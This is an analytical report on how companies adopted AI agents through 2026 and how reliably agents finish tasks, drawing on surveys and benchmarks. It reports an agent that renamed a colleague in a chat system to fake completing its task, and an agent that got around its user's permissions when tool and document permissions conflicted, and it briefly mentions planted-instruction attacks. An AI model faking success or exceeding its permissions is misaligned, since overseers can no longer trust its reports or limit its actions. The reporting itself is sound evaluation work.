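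Agents did less well outside companies. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reportedly had about four million weekly users soon after its launch in July 2025, but The Information reported that the number fell below one million within months. Some fall was inevitable because many people try a new product once out of curiosity. But a useful assistant for shopping and travel should have gained users as word spread, and Claude Code gained users over much the same period. The totals don't show why people left. Users may have found the agent unreliable or slow, or never had a task worth giving it.

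*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, December 2025), published by Perplexity, analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with the company's AI browser, Comet, and its agent. Personal use made up 55% of requests to the agent, professional use 30% and education 16%. Among more specific uses, coursework and shopping were the largest categories. People in wealthier countries and in knowledge-intensive jobs were more likely to use the agent.

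This is evidence of demand for browser agents, including at work, but the people in the study had chosen to install an AI browser and are not typical. Several of the researchers worked for Perplexity. The study also counts requests, such as booking a flight, whether or not the agent carried them out correctly. Most of the use was for personal errands or studying, which is very different from agents doing the work of a company's employees.

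### What revenue can and cannot show

Revenue is better evidence than surveys in one respect, because customers have to pay, as programmers did for Claude Code. But Anthropic gave an annualised figure for Claude Code, which usually means recent revenue projected over a full year. That figure measures the current pace of sales, and customers may leave before the year is over.

A company's total revenue is much less informative, because a subscriber who never opened ChatGPT agent paid OpenAI the same as one who used it every day. Even revenue from a single agent can't show how many people use it, how much they let it do alone or how often it succeeds.

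Usage-based pricing makes this problem worse. The developer pays for the text the model reads and writes, and an agent's loop may call the model dozens of times. Blake cites a McKinsey estimate that work done by agents takes five to thirty times as much computing as a chatbot query. Suppose a company sends 100 queries a day to a chatbot, then moves ten of them to an agent that needs twenty times the computing. Its total use rises from 100 units to 290, although its staff are asking for no more work. An agent that succeeds on its third attempt also earns its seller more than one that succeeds on its first.

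In KPMG's survey for the second quarter of 2026, only 26% of organisations could see the full running costs of their AI systems in real time. Blake reports that roughly 93% of participants in the next survey had exceeded their AI budgets. Some had presumably found more good uses than they expected, but unplanned spending is weak evidence that customers thought the work was worth the price.

Employers can also inflate usage figures by rewarding employees for using more AI. KPMG found that 41% of leaders would consider doing this through incentives and leaderboards, a practice called "token-maxxing". An employee could then climb the leaderboard by leaving an agent running on a pointless task. KPMG has an interest in selling better cost controls, but such rewards can still make the volume of use a poor measure of useful work.

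### Effects on companies' output

Altman's forecast was about what companies produce. McKinsey's closest measure of this is the share of respondents who say that AI has contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). That share was 39% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, although the share of large organisations scaling agents rose by 13 points between the surveys. The share of high performers also stayed at about 6%.

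This is evidence against a large effect on most companies, but earnings are an imperfect measure of output. A company might use agents to produce more and then lose the gain to lower prices or the cost of running the agents. Redesigning work around a new technology also takes time, so companies that began scaling agents in early 2026 had little chance to see results by May. The question also covers every kind of AI and counts a contribution of any size, so the 37% wouldn't change if agents doubled the benefit at companies that already reported one.

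High performers, a group of only 92 respondents, were more than three times as likely as other companies to be scaling agents in most functions. They also spent more on AI, and nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Agents may raise earnings, but with these data nobody can separate their effect from that of being a well-run company with money to spend.

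Respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, but they most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Much of the saving may therefore come from older kinds of AI, such as systems that forecast demand.

Employment changed less than companies had expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Agents could still have taken over work from employees and freed them for other tasks. Eighty percent of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, though METR's trial with programmers suggests that people judge this poorly.

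Chief executives were more positive when KPMG asked them about agents directly. In the survey of 400, reported by InfoCom, 39% saw significant improvements in efficiency or growth and 43% saw moderate effects in targeted uses. The executives answered in October 2026 and had approved the spending themselves.

Software offers a more direct test because programmers leave records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases of finished software by only 30%. At those rates, a team that used to make 100 code changes for every ten releases would make 280 changes for every 13, so the number of changes per release would more than double.

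Some of the extra changes may have made each release better, and some may have been false starts that were easy to throw away. AI may also have sped up writing code much more than reviewing and testing it, which people have to do before a release. The study alone can't show which explanation is right. Downloads did not rise along with releases, so the additional software doesn't seem to have attracted a matching increase in users.

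A 30% increase in releases would still be a material change for a software company. It supports a limited version of Altman's claim, that AI helped programmers finish more products. But the study measures AI tools in general, and its results appeared well after the year he was writing about. In other kinds of work, agents are unlikely to have materially changed most companies' output in 2025, given the flat earnings figure and how few chief executives call agents transformative.

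## What organisations that run agents say limits them

Company surveys count agents but rarely record what each one is allowed to do. Engineers whose agents reached users in 2025 mostly described systems that followed a set plan, took a few steps at a time and left important decisions to people. The main reason they gave for these limits was reliability. Managers surveyed in 2026 more often named security and governance. They ranked cost surprisingly low, given how many companies were overspending on AI.

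### Short runs and fixed sequences

The most detailed evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot with real users. Only 111 respondents stated what stage their system had reached, and about four in five of those systems were in production or a pilot. Most of the other 220 responses therefore came from people who gave no stage, and can't be counted as failures.

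Every question was optional, so the percentages describe small groups. Of the 60 respondents with deployed systems who said how many steps their agent could take before it needed input from a user, 47% said four or fewer and 68% said ten or fewer. Such limits matter because errors compound over a long task. But a low number isn't always a restriction, since an agent that answers a question in three steps may have finished. The interviewed teams attributed their limits to the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of agents' plans and the time users would have to wait, the last of which is not a reliability problem.

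Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the order of tasks in advance. The model still made choices within a task, such as which documents to look up, but it couldn't rearrange the tasks or set itself a new goal. Many of these systems are close to workflows. Just one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updated old code to run on newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and worked only in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

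Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on human checks to judge whether the agent's output was good, 52% had another model grade it and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues write that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't show which was primary. The human category also included red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a team can do that just once, before launch. The 74% is therefore not the share of agents that need a person's approval for every action.

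Survey respondents also ranked five groups of concerns by importance. Core technical performance came first for 38%, compliance and user trust for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%. Only 29 people answered, so the 38% is 11 people and the 3% is one. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true figure for technical performance could be from about 20% to 56%. The technical performance category also covers speed and the ability to serve more users, as well as reliability. The interviews are better evidence that reliability came first, because the teams explained what they had restricted and why.

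### How restrictions made agents usable

Pan and colleagues found that teams had mostly worked around their agents' unreliability by limiting the harm a mistake could do. This may explain how the agents reached users even if reliability was the main problem.

Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigated failures in live systems, wrote a report and proposed a plan, which an engineer then carried out. A wrong diagnosis wasted the engineer's time but couldn't take down another server. Three teams had software test their agents' changes in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a system, before the changes reached the real one. Another team built a layer of simplified tools and let its agent reach live systems only through them. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and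 documents had conflicting permissions.

Interviewed teams also said they often started with colleagues as users, because mistakes did less harm and someone could step in. Employees were the main users of 52% of the deployed systems in the survey. Starting with colleagues wasn't an option for everyone, since 15 of the 20 interviewed systems served other companies. Agents for outside users tended to have especially tight restrictions, such as a fixed set of documents, a fixed sequence of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps.

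A fixed sequence of steps makes an agent more consistent, and read-only access reduces the damage when it fails. These measures don't make the underlying model more accurate, and they limit what the agent can do. The teams deployed agents but narrowed their powers because of reliability, as did the manufacturer that lets its agent draft a payment but not send it.

The same restrictions provided much of the teams' security. Interviewed teams said they put correctness first and got security mainly from the system's design. A read-only agent can't change a supplier's bank details, even if a planted instruction tells it to. It might still reveal what it has read, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. A healthcare team protected its patients' records with a contract that barred the model's provider from training on them. This was sensible, but it didn't protect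 the records against an outsider's instructions.

The survey put security in the same category as testing and connections to older systems, so it can't show how much engineers worried about attacks. Pan and colleagues cite the low ranking of compliance and user trust as evidence that security was a secondary concern, but that category covers privacy and regulation, not attacks. Some teams may have worried little about attacks because their agents had so few powers. If so, security would become more pressing as soon as someone proposed giving an agent more powers.

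### An agent for insurance approvals

One interviewed team built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The agent completes each task by itself, but the team has set the goals, and the nurses who use it still have to interpret the results. A second model scores how confident the team can be in each response. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

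Suppose the agent handles 100 requests a day and 80 of its responses get high scores. If experts review the other 20 and a random tenth of the 80, they read 28 responses a day. If four of the 80 contain a mistake, the random sample will catch about one every two and a half days, and the rest will reach a nurse with a high score. The team still saves time because it reviews far fewer than 100 responses in depth, but it can't safely drop the reviews until it knows how often the high scores are wrong.

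Learning whether an agent works well in regulated work takes a long time. Little public data exists for such work, and one team spent months collecting and labelling examples. Once the agent is in use, the team may discover a mistake only when an approval is late or someone loses money. If the team changes the agent's instructions, it may not know for weeks whether the change made things better or worse.

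Speed and price seem to matter much less to the teams interviewed. They said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague, and that running costs were negligible compared with the salaries of medical professionals and senior engineers. A quick way to check its agent's answers might persuade the insurance team to give the agent more freedom, but a cheaper model probably wouldn't.

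Programmers often get fast feedback on an agent's work, which helps to explain why coding agents grew faster than other kinds. Agents were also used in fields where feedback is slower. Of 69 deployed systems in the survey, 44% were for finance and banking and 42% for corporate services, though a system could belong to more than one field.

### Teams that gave up

Pan and colleagues set out to learn from teams that had successfully deployed agents, so their study can't show how many organisations rejected or withdrew agents, or whether reliability was the reason. A company that tested an invoice agent, saw it pay the wrong supplier and cancelled the project would not appear in their main results. The questionnaire had an option for retired systems, but the study does not report separately on why their owners retired them.

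Leaving out failed projects could distort the ranking of causes in either direction. Omitting those that failed because the agent was unreliable would make reliability look less important than it was. But projects that failed because they were too expensive or not useful enough are missing too. Teams that still have an agent have usually found the money and a use for it, so reliability may top their list partly because they have already dealt with those other problems.

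The researchers recruited through their professional networks and through agent-building events, several of which were connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers say their results describe the leading edge of agent development, not the whole field. Companies with fewer specialists may have found it harder to build sandboxes or collect months of test data.

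When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the survey results, the agents could take more steps before needing a person. The researchers think teams reduce autonomy on the way to production. The interviews fit that explanation, but the prototypes were different systems from the production agents, and some were never meant for customers. Confirming the explanation would require following the same agents from prototype to launch.

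### Better models and old restrictions

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which tested leading models on realistic tasks, attributes the restrictions to models not yet being reliable enough to work independently for long periods. If so, companies will probably relax the restrictions as models improve. Pan and colleagues think organisations may deliberately keep humans involved even then. For example, a hospital might want a nurse to make the final decision even if the agent rarely made mistakes, because someone has to be responsible.

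Replacing the model can also make an existing agent worse. Teams write instructions and tests to suit one model's behaviour, and a newer model may respond differently. One interviewed team kept an old model running alongside the new one because the upgrade would have broken parts of its agent.

The problem persisted in 2026. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reported an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous year. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found it almost effortless. The question covered all AI systems, so the figures for agents alone may differ. Still, the results suggest that a company's agents may not benefit from a new model's higher test scores for weeks or months.

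### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that support for letting agents change live software without a person's approval fell in the summer of 2026. In VentureBeat's July survey, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they allowed some changes based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

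The July and August surveys sampled separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% of the 140 respondents in August. That difference can't explain the fall, because final decision-makers were more willing than other respondents to do without human review, so having more of them should have raised the total slightly. Among final decision-makers alone, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%.

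The samples also seem to have differed in ways the job titles don't capture. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the August respondents probably worked at rather different companies. In an earlier round, which Machine Learning Times republished, about two-thirds of respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If that figure has the same base, July was unusually high and the fall since the earlier round was about 11 points, not 19.

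The August figure of 56% also combines the 32% of organisations with autonomous agents that already allowed some unreviewed changes with the 24% that were building towards it. If a company postpones its plans, the total falls even though no existing agent has been restricted. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that some managers became more cautious, but poor evidence that they restricted agents already in use.

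Respondents had reason to be cautious about automated checks. In the previous year, 61% of those whose organisations test AI before release had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers. Plumb notes that the survey doesn't establish why opinion changed.

### How many agents act without approval

Other surveys differ widely on how often agents act alone. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026), an IT services company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers for the consultancy Avanade. APMdigest's *Enterprises Are Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point* reports results from Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports a survey of 200 leaders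 that the cloud consultancy commissioned.

| Survey | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TCS | Agents carry out decisions without human approval across several functions or business areas | 10% |
| Dynatrace (APMdigest) | The organisation uses "fully autonomous agents" | 13% |
| VentureBeat, August (Plumb) | Some low-risk changes to live software go ahead without human review | 32% of organisations with autonomous agents |
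| Avanade (Help Net Security) | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or completes whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the kind of AI |
| Caylent | The organisation runs agents autonomously in production | 59.5% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the questions. A company that lets an agent do nothing unsupervised except issue refunds would not count towards TCS's 10%. Avanade's question covers five kinds of AI, including predictive software and the automation of routine processes, so a program that follows fixed rules to copy invoice totals between databases could count.

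Dynatrace's 13% is probably the share of organisations that used only autonomous agents. Another 64% used a mixture of autonomous and supervised agents, and 23% used only supervised ones, which brings the total to 100%. So 77% probably used at least some autonomous agents, but people still verified 69% of agents' decisions. As in 2025, companies seem to have let agents act alone in limited areas while people checked most of the rest.

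Only 9% of the executives in the TCS survey reported agents that could securely coordinate work across their company's applications. The manufacturer's agent would need to do this to get from the customer's email to the payment. The word "securely" makes the answer hard to interpret, because an executive might say no either because the agent can't do the work or because nobody trusts it to. Of the respondents, 44% said that important business knowledge remained in employees' heads or scattered documents, which would hold back even a perfectly reliable agent.

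In Avanade's survey, 87% of respondents said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Among companies that had introduced or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems and 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing or what permissions it had. But 87% also wanted faster authorisation to stay competitive, so some of the managers asking for better controls may have wanted quicker approvals. Only 36% put security, governance or regulation among the biggest barriers to their company becoming a leader in AI.

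### Cost, integration and unclear value

Surveys that compared cost with security usually ranked cost lower. Leaders in the TCS survey put security, risk and governance ahead of cost, speed and ease of deployment when deciding how and where to use AI. In Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026), 47% called accountability, a category that includes security, the most important factor in choosing a tool, while 15% of IT leaders called budget a meaningful challenge. In CrewAI's *Agentic AI Reaches Tipping Point* (2026), a survey of 500 executives, 34% chose security and governance as their main criterion for an agent platform. Integration was next at 30%, followed by reliability at 24%, and quick returns on investment came last at 2%.

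These rankings don't show that the value of agents was clear, because executives comparing agent platforms have usually already decided that agents are worth buying. All 500 of CrewAI's respondents planned to expand their use of agents.

The companies running the surveys also tend to find problems that their own products address. Jitterbit markets "accountable AI". Boomi sells integration software, and its *86% Of Enterprises Have Deployed AI Agents. Just 34% Trust Them* (2026) identifies integration as the clearest difference between companies that trust their agents and those that don't. ChapsVision (2026), which sells software that supplies agents with company knowledge, reported that 86% of leaders named reliability, security, privacy and accuracy as the top obstacles, but it grouped the four together, so the figure doesn't show which mattered most.

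Accounts of what companies spent give better evidence on cost. Most respondents to Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026) expected to increase their budgets for agents, which suggests that price wasn't stopping them. But TCS found that 39% of companies were still assessing whether AI produced enough value to justify its computing costs. *IA en entreprise* (Ducellier, 2026), a French article on the same survey, calls unpredictable costs a major obstacle alongside data quality and cybersecurity, whereas TCS's own announcement emphasises security. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of companies could not stop an agent's excessive spending in real time, which is as much an oversight problem as a cost problem.

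The 2025 interviews may understate cost as a limit because the agents did little. An agent that takes four steps and then waits for a nurse uses far less computing than one that works alone for hours. If companies removed the restrictions, they would pay for many more steps and might rank cost higher. McKinsey's finding that high performers were more likely to report cost limits on their coding agents fits this explanation.

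Integration was an obstacle, but it is hard to separate from security. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to connect their agents to older systems with their own security and compliance requirements, which limited what the agents could do or where the teams could deploy them. Boomi found that 55% of the best-prepared organisations had high confidence in their agents, compared with 22% of the least prepared. Its measure of preparation included governance as well as integration, so the difference can't show that better integration raised confidence.

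Unclear value is the hardest cause to assess. 80% of respondents with deployed agents wanted higher productivity, but only 39% of those who answered Pan and colleagues' question about alternatives had compared their agent with another way of doing the work. Of those who had, 83% preferred the agent. That is encouraging, but most teams still lacked firm evidence that the agent was better than what it replaced.

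Engineers in 2025 named correctness as their main concern, while executives in 2026 named security. Opinion may have changed as agents gained access to more systems, but the two groups also have different jobs, since engineers see agents' mistakes every day and executives have to answer for data leaks. Neither concern stopped companies from adding agents. Jitterbit claimed that security concerns had left 95% of companies waiting to scale, yet its respondents had an average of 28 agents and expected to have 40 within a year.

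## How reliably agents finish tasks in controlled tests

Controlled tests support the engineers who said that unreliability made them restrict their agents. The best agents of 2025 failed about 70% of the tasks in a simulated office and nearly all of a set of real freelance projects. By November 2026, the best models completed two-fifths of the same freelance projects. But agents improved much more at completing hard tasks than at getting the same task right every time.

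### How errors compound

If one wrong step ruins a 20-step task and each step independently succeeds with probability $p$, an agent finishes the task with probability $p^{20}$. Raising $p$ from 95% to 99% more than doubles the agent's success rate, from 36% to 82%.

| Success per step | 4-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
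| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

To finish 95% of 20-step tasks, an agent would have to get about 99.7% of its steps right. A small gain in accuracy per step can make a long task practical, so agents may seem to improve suddenly even if the underlying models improve steadily.

Real agents depart from this arithmetic partly because they can recover from errors. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but repairs four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and it finishes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* gives an example from a simulated computer shop. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled as one word. Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and told the customer the shop didn't sell the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing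 at first, but it recognised that something was odd and searched by product name instead.

Agents' errors are also correlated. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record will probably get the meeting and the payment wrong too, so mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its 20-step tasks and gets 10% of the steps wrong in the other half. It still gets 95% of its steps right on average, but it finishes 56% of the tasks, compared with 36% if its errors were independent. Correlation can also make errors harder to catch, because an agent that has misread a request may check its work against the same misreading and find nothing wrong.

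### Success on every run

A company that gives an agent the same job every day needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that eight in a row succeed is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

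Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the same agent scores almost 100%. This measure makes sense when someone can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, but not for tasks such as sending payments, where they can't simply discard the wrong attempts.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of $k$ runs contain no failure:

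$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, both runs succeed in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 80%.

An agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 of at least 43%. If it always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

### Tests of customer service and office work

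Yao and colleagues worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. In their test, an agent helps a shop or airline customer while following the company's written rules. Another language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle and exchange a chair. The agent asks questions, looks up the order and updates a database. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the customer received the necessary information. Because the simulated customer words the request differently each time, repeated runs test whether the agent can cope with small changes in wording.

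In mid-2024, GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested. It completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, but its pass^8 for the shop tasks, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so GPT-4o's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Even so, it can't have been completely dependable on more than about a quarter of the shop tasks.

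Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. For example, it chose the wrong lamp for a customer who wanted a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. In another 25%, the agent made the wrong decision, often because it didn't follow the rules. In one case, the shop allowed only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged one item immediately, so the customer couldn't exchange the other. In the remaining 19%, the agent dealt with only part of the request.

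The researchers also removed the written rules from GPT-4o's instructions. Its score on the shop tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules were more arbitrary, its score fell from 33% to 11%. An agent that did well in a demonstration could therefore do much worse at a company with unusual policies.

The airline scores are less trustworthy than the shop scores. According to Rabanser and colleagues, a later check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When they tested newer models on the other 26 tasks, accuracy was significantly higher than on the full set, so GPT-4o's 35% is probably too low.

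*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of work. It simulated a small software company with internal websites for code, files, project management and chat, and used language models to play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks included programming, finance and human resources. The best model completed 24.0% of them with the earlier version of the agent software. In a revised edition of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, completed 30.3% with a newer version of the software.

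Gemini's agent earned about 48% of the available points, so it did part of the work on many tasks it didn't finish. Each attempt cost a little over $4, or about $14 for every task completed. That is cheap compared with an employee's time, but it leaves out the time someone would need to find the 70% of tasks the agent failed.

Some agents failed in ways a new employee probably wouldn't. One got stuck because it couldn't close a welcome message. Another asked a colleague whom to meet next, received a name and stopped without contacting the person. A third couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. That was worse than leaving the task unfinished, because the agent changed a company record to make it look as if it had succeeded.

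Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative or financial work, although people usually need more training to be programmers. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding, and that models have little opportunity to learn from companies' private administrative records. Coding agents may therefore have spread first partly because they worked better than other agents, as well as because programmers could easily check their work.

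By December 2025, customer-service agents could handle more complicated requests. In the computer shop that Surge AI built for *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, GPT-5.2 completed 61% of 150 tasks, compared with 57% for the earlier GPT-5. The score of Google's best model rose from 19% to 40% in one generation. GPT-4o also scored 61% in the τ-bench shop, but the tasks there were different, so the matching scores don't show a lack of progress.

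GPT-5 also made different mistakes from weaker models. The weaker models put information in the wrong field, such as entering a customer's loyalty tier where the database expected a customer number. GPT-5 mostly used the tools correctly but sometimes misunderstood people. One customer asked about graphics cards and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." She was almost certainly identifying herself, but GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account. The update would look valid in a log, so such mistakes may be harder to catch than a badly formed database query.

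In 2025, these scores gave companies good reason to keep a person involved in an agent's work. A narrower agent might not have failed as often, since the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose tasks and tools to suit their agents.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do whole projects that people had paid freelancers to do. The 240 projects included architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

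| Results published | Best agent | Share of projects acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By early July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The 2026 figures come from two later updates. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave the results up to July. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news article, reported the 10 November ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 second at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third at 20.8%. The record therefore depends heavily on one model, although the next two also beat July's best score.

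Part of the improvement came from larger budgets and more checking. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the July results, the researchers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. A company could do the same, so the higher scores are real, but they don't measure improvement in the models alone.

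Checking by another model has limits, however. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. The evaluator had to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this. An agent that has difficulty using professional software will also have difficulty judging work made with it.

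A score of 41.3% is a large improvement on 2.5%, but the client still has to find the 58.7% of projects that aren't good enough. The evaluators also judged one finished submission per project, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent would succeed again.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried agents on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two named in its title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A freelance client might accept work that an employer would send back, and Epoch's tasks are a small sample from a single organisation. Still, agents in late 2026 could do much of a professional's task,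 but not well enough to hand in.

### Long tasks on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), published by XLANG Lab in June, uses tasks closer to the work of the manufacturer's agent. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the company's guide, match receipts in the mailbox to bank charges, and find employee details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do.

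Claude Opus 4.8 performed best, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full and scoring 54.8% with credit for partly finished work. The same model scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes.

Compounding errors may explain much of this drop. Agents average about 30 steps on the original test. On the new one, Opus 4.8 averaged 190 steps when it took one action at a time, and it completed 18.5% of the tasks. With the same error rate per step as on the original test, it would have completed roughly 32%. This estimate is rough because the steps in both tests vary in difficulty, but it suggests that the longer tasks were also harder in other ways.

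In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents were usually good at clicking, typing and writing code. But they forgot conditions the user had stated, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking and skipped final checks. Recovering from mistakes can in principle keep errors from compounding, but the agents devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovery and repair. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take over 163 minutes.

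Failed attempts also raised the cost of each completed task. The best run with Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed, which is more than many employers would pay for 1.6 hours of work. GPT-5.5 cost about $196 per completed task.

Newer models have appeared, so 20.6% may no longer be the record. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), published in August, used the same tasks and the same rule for full completion, but let its agent type system commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Any difference from the June results would therefore partly reflect better tools. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), published in September, reported 75.7% for Claude Opus 5 on tasks that need 3.45 applications on average, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Its tasks differ from those used in June, so its results can't show how far agents have progressed since then. Opus 5 sometimes kept taking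 irrelevant actions after finishing its task, in some cases for more than 50 steps, which might do harm on a customer's real account.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR measures agents by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly programming and related technical work, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

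On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it fails about half of tasks that long. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so a company that could accept one failure in five would have to give it tasks less than a tenth as long. Few companies would accept that failure rate for payments.

Errors that compound at a steady rate explain only part of the gap. If the model had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The actual figure is much shorter, probably because some short tasks are difficult for reasons unrelated to length. If METR's curve kept its shape at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. This estimate extrapolates from only two points, but it illustrates how quickly the usable task length shrinks as an employer tolerates fewer mistakes.

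Later models have much longer time horizons than Opus 4.5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. In OSWorld 2.0, the more recent Opus 4.7 completed fewer than a quarter of office and creative tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. 新智元 reports that in the Remote Labor Index, projects that took people longer weren't generally harder for agents. An agent with a five-hour time horizon in programming may therefore still fail at an office task such as processing an expense claim.

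### Capability and consistency

Capability is whether an agent can do a task, and consistency is whether it gets the same result each time. To compare the two, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, simulated software faults and small changes to the tools.

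Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly. That score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled software faults well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning.

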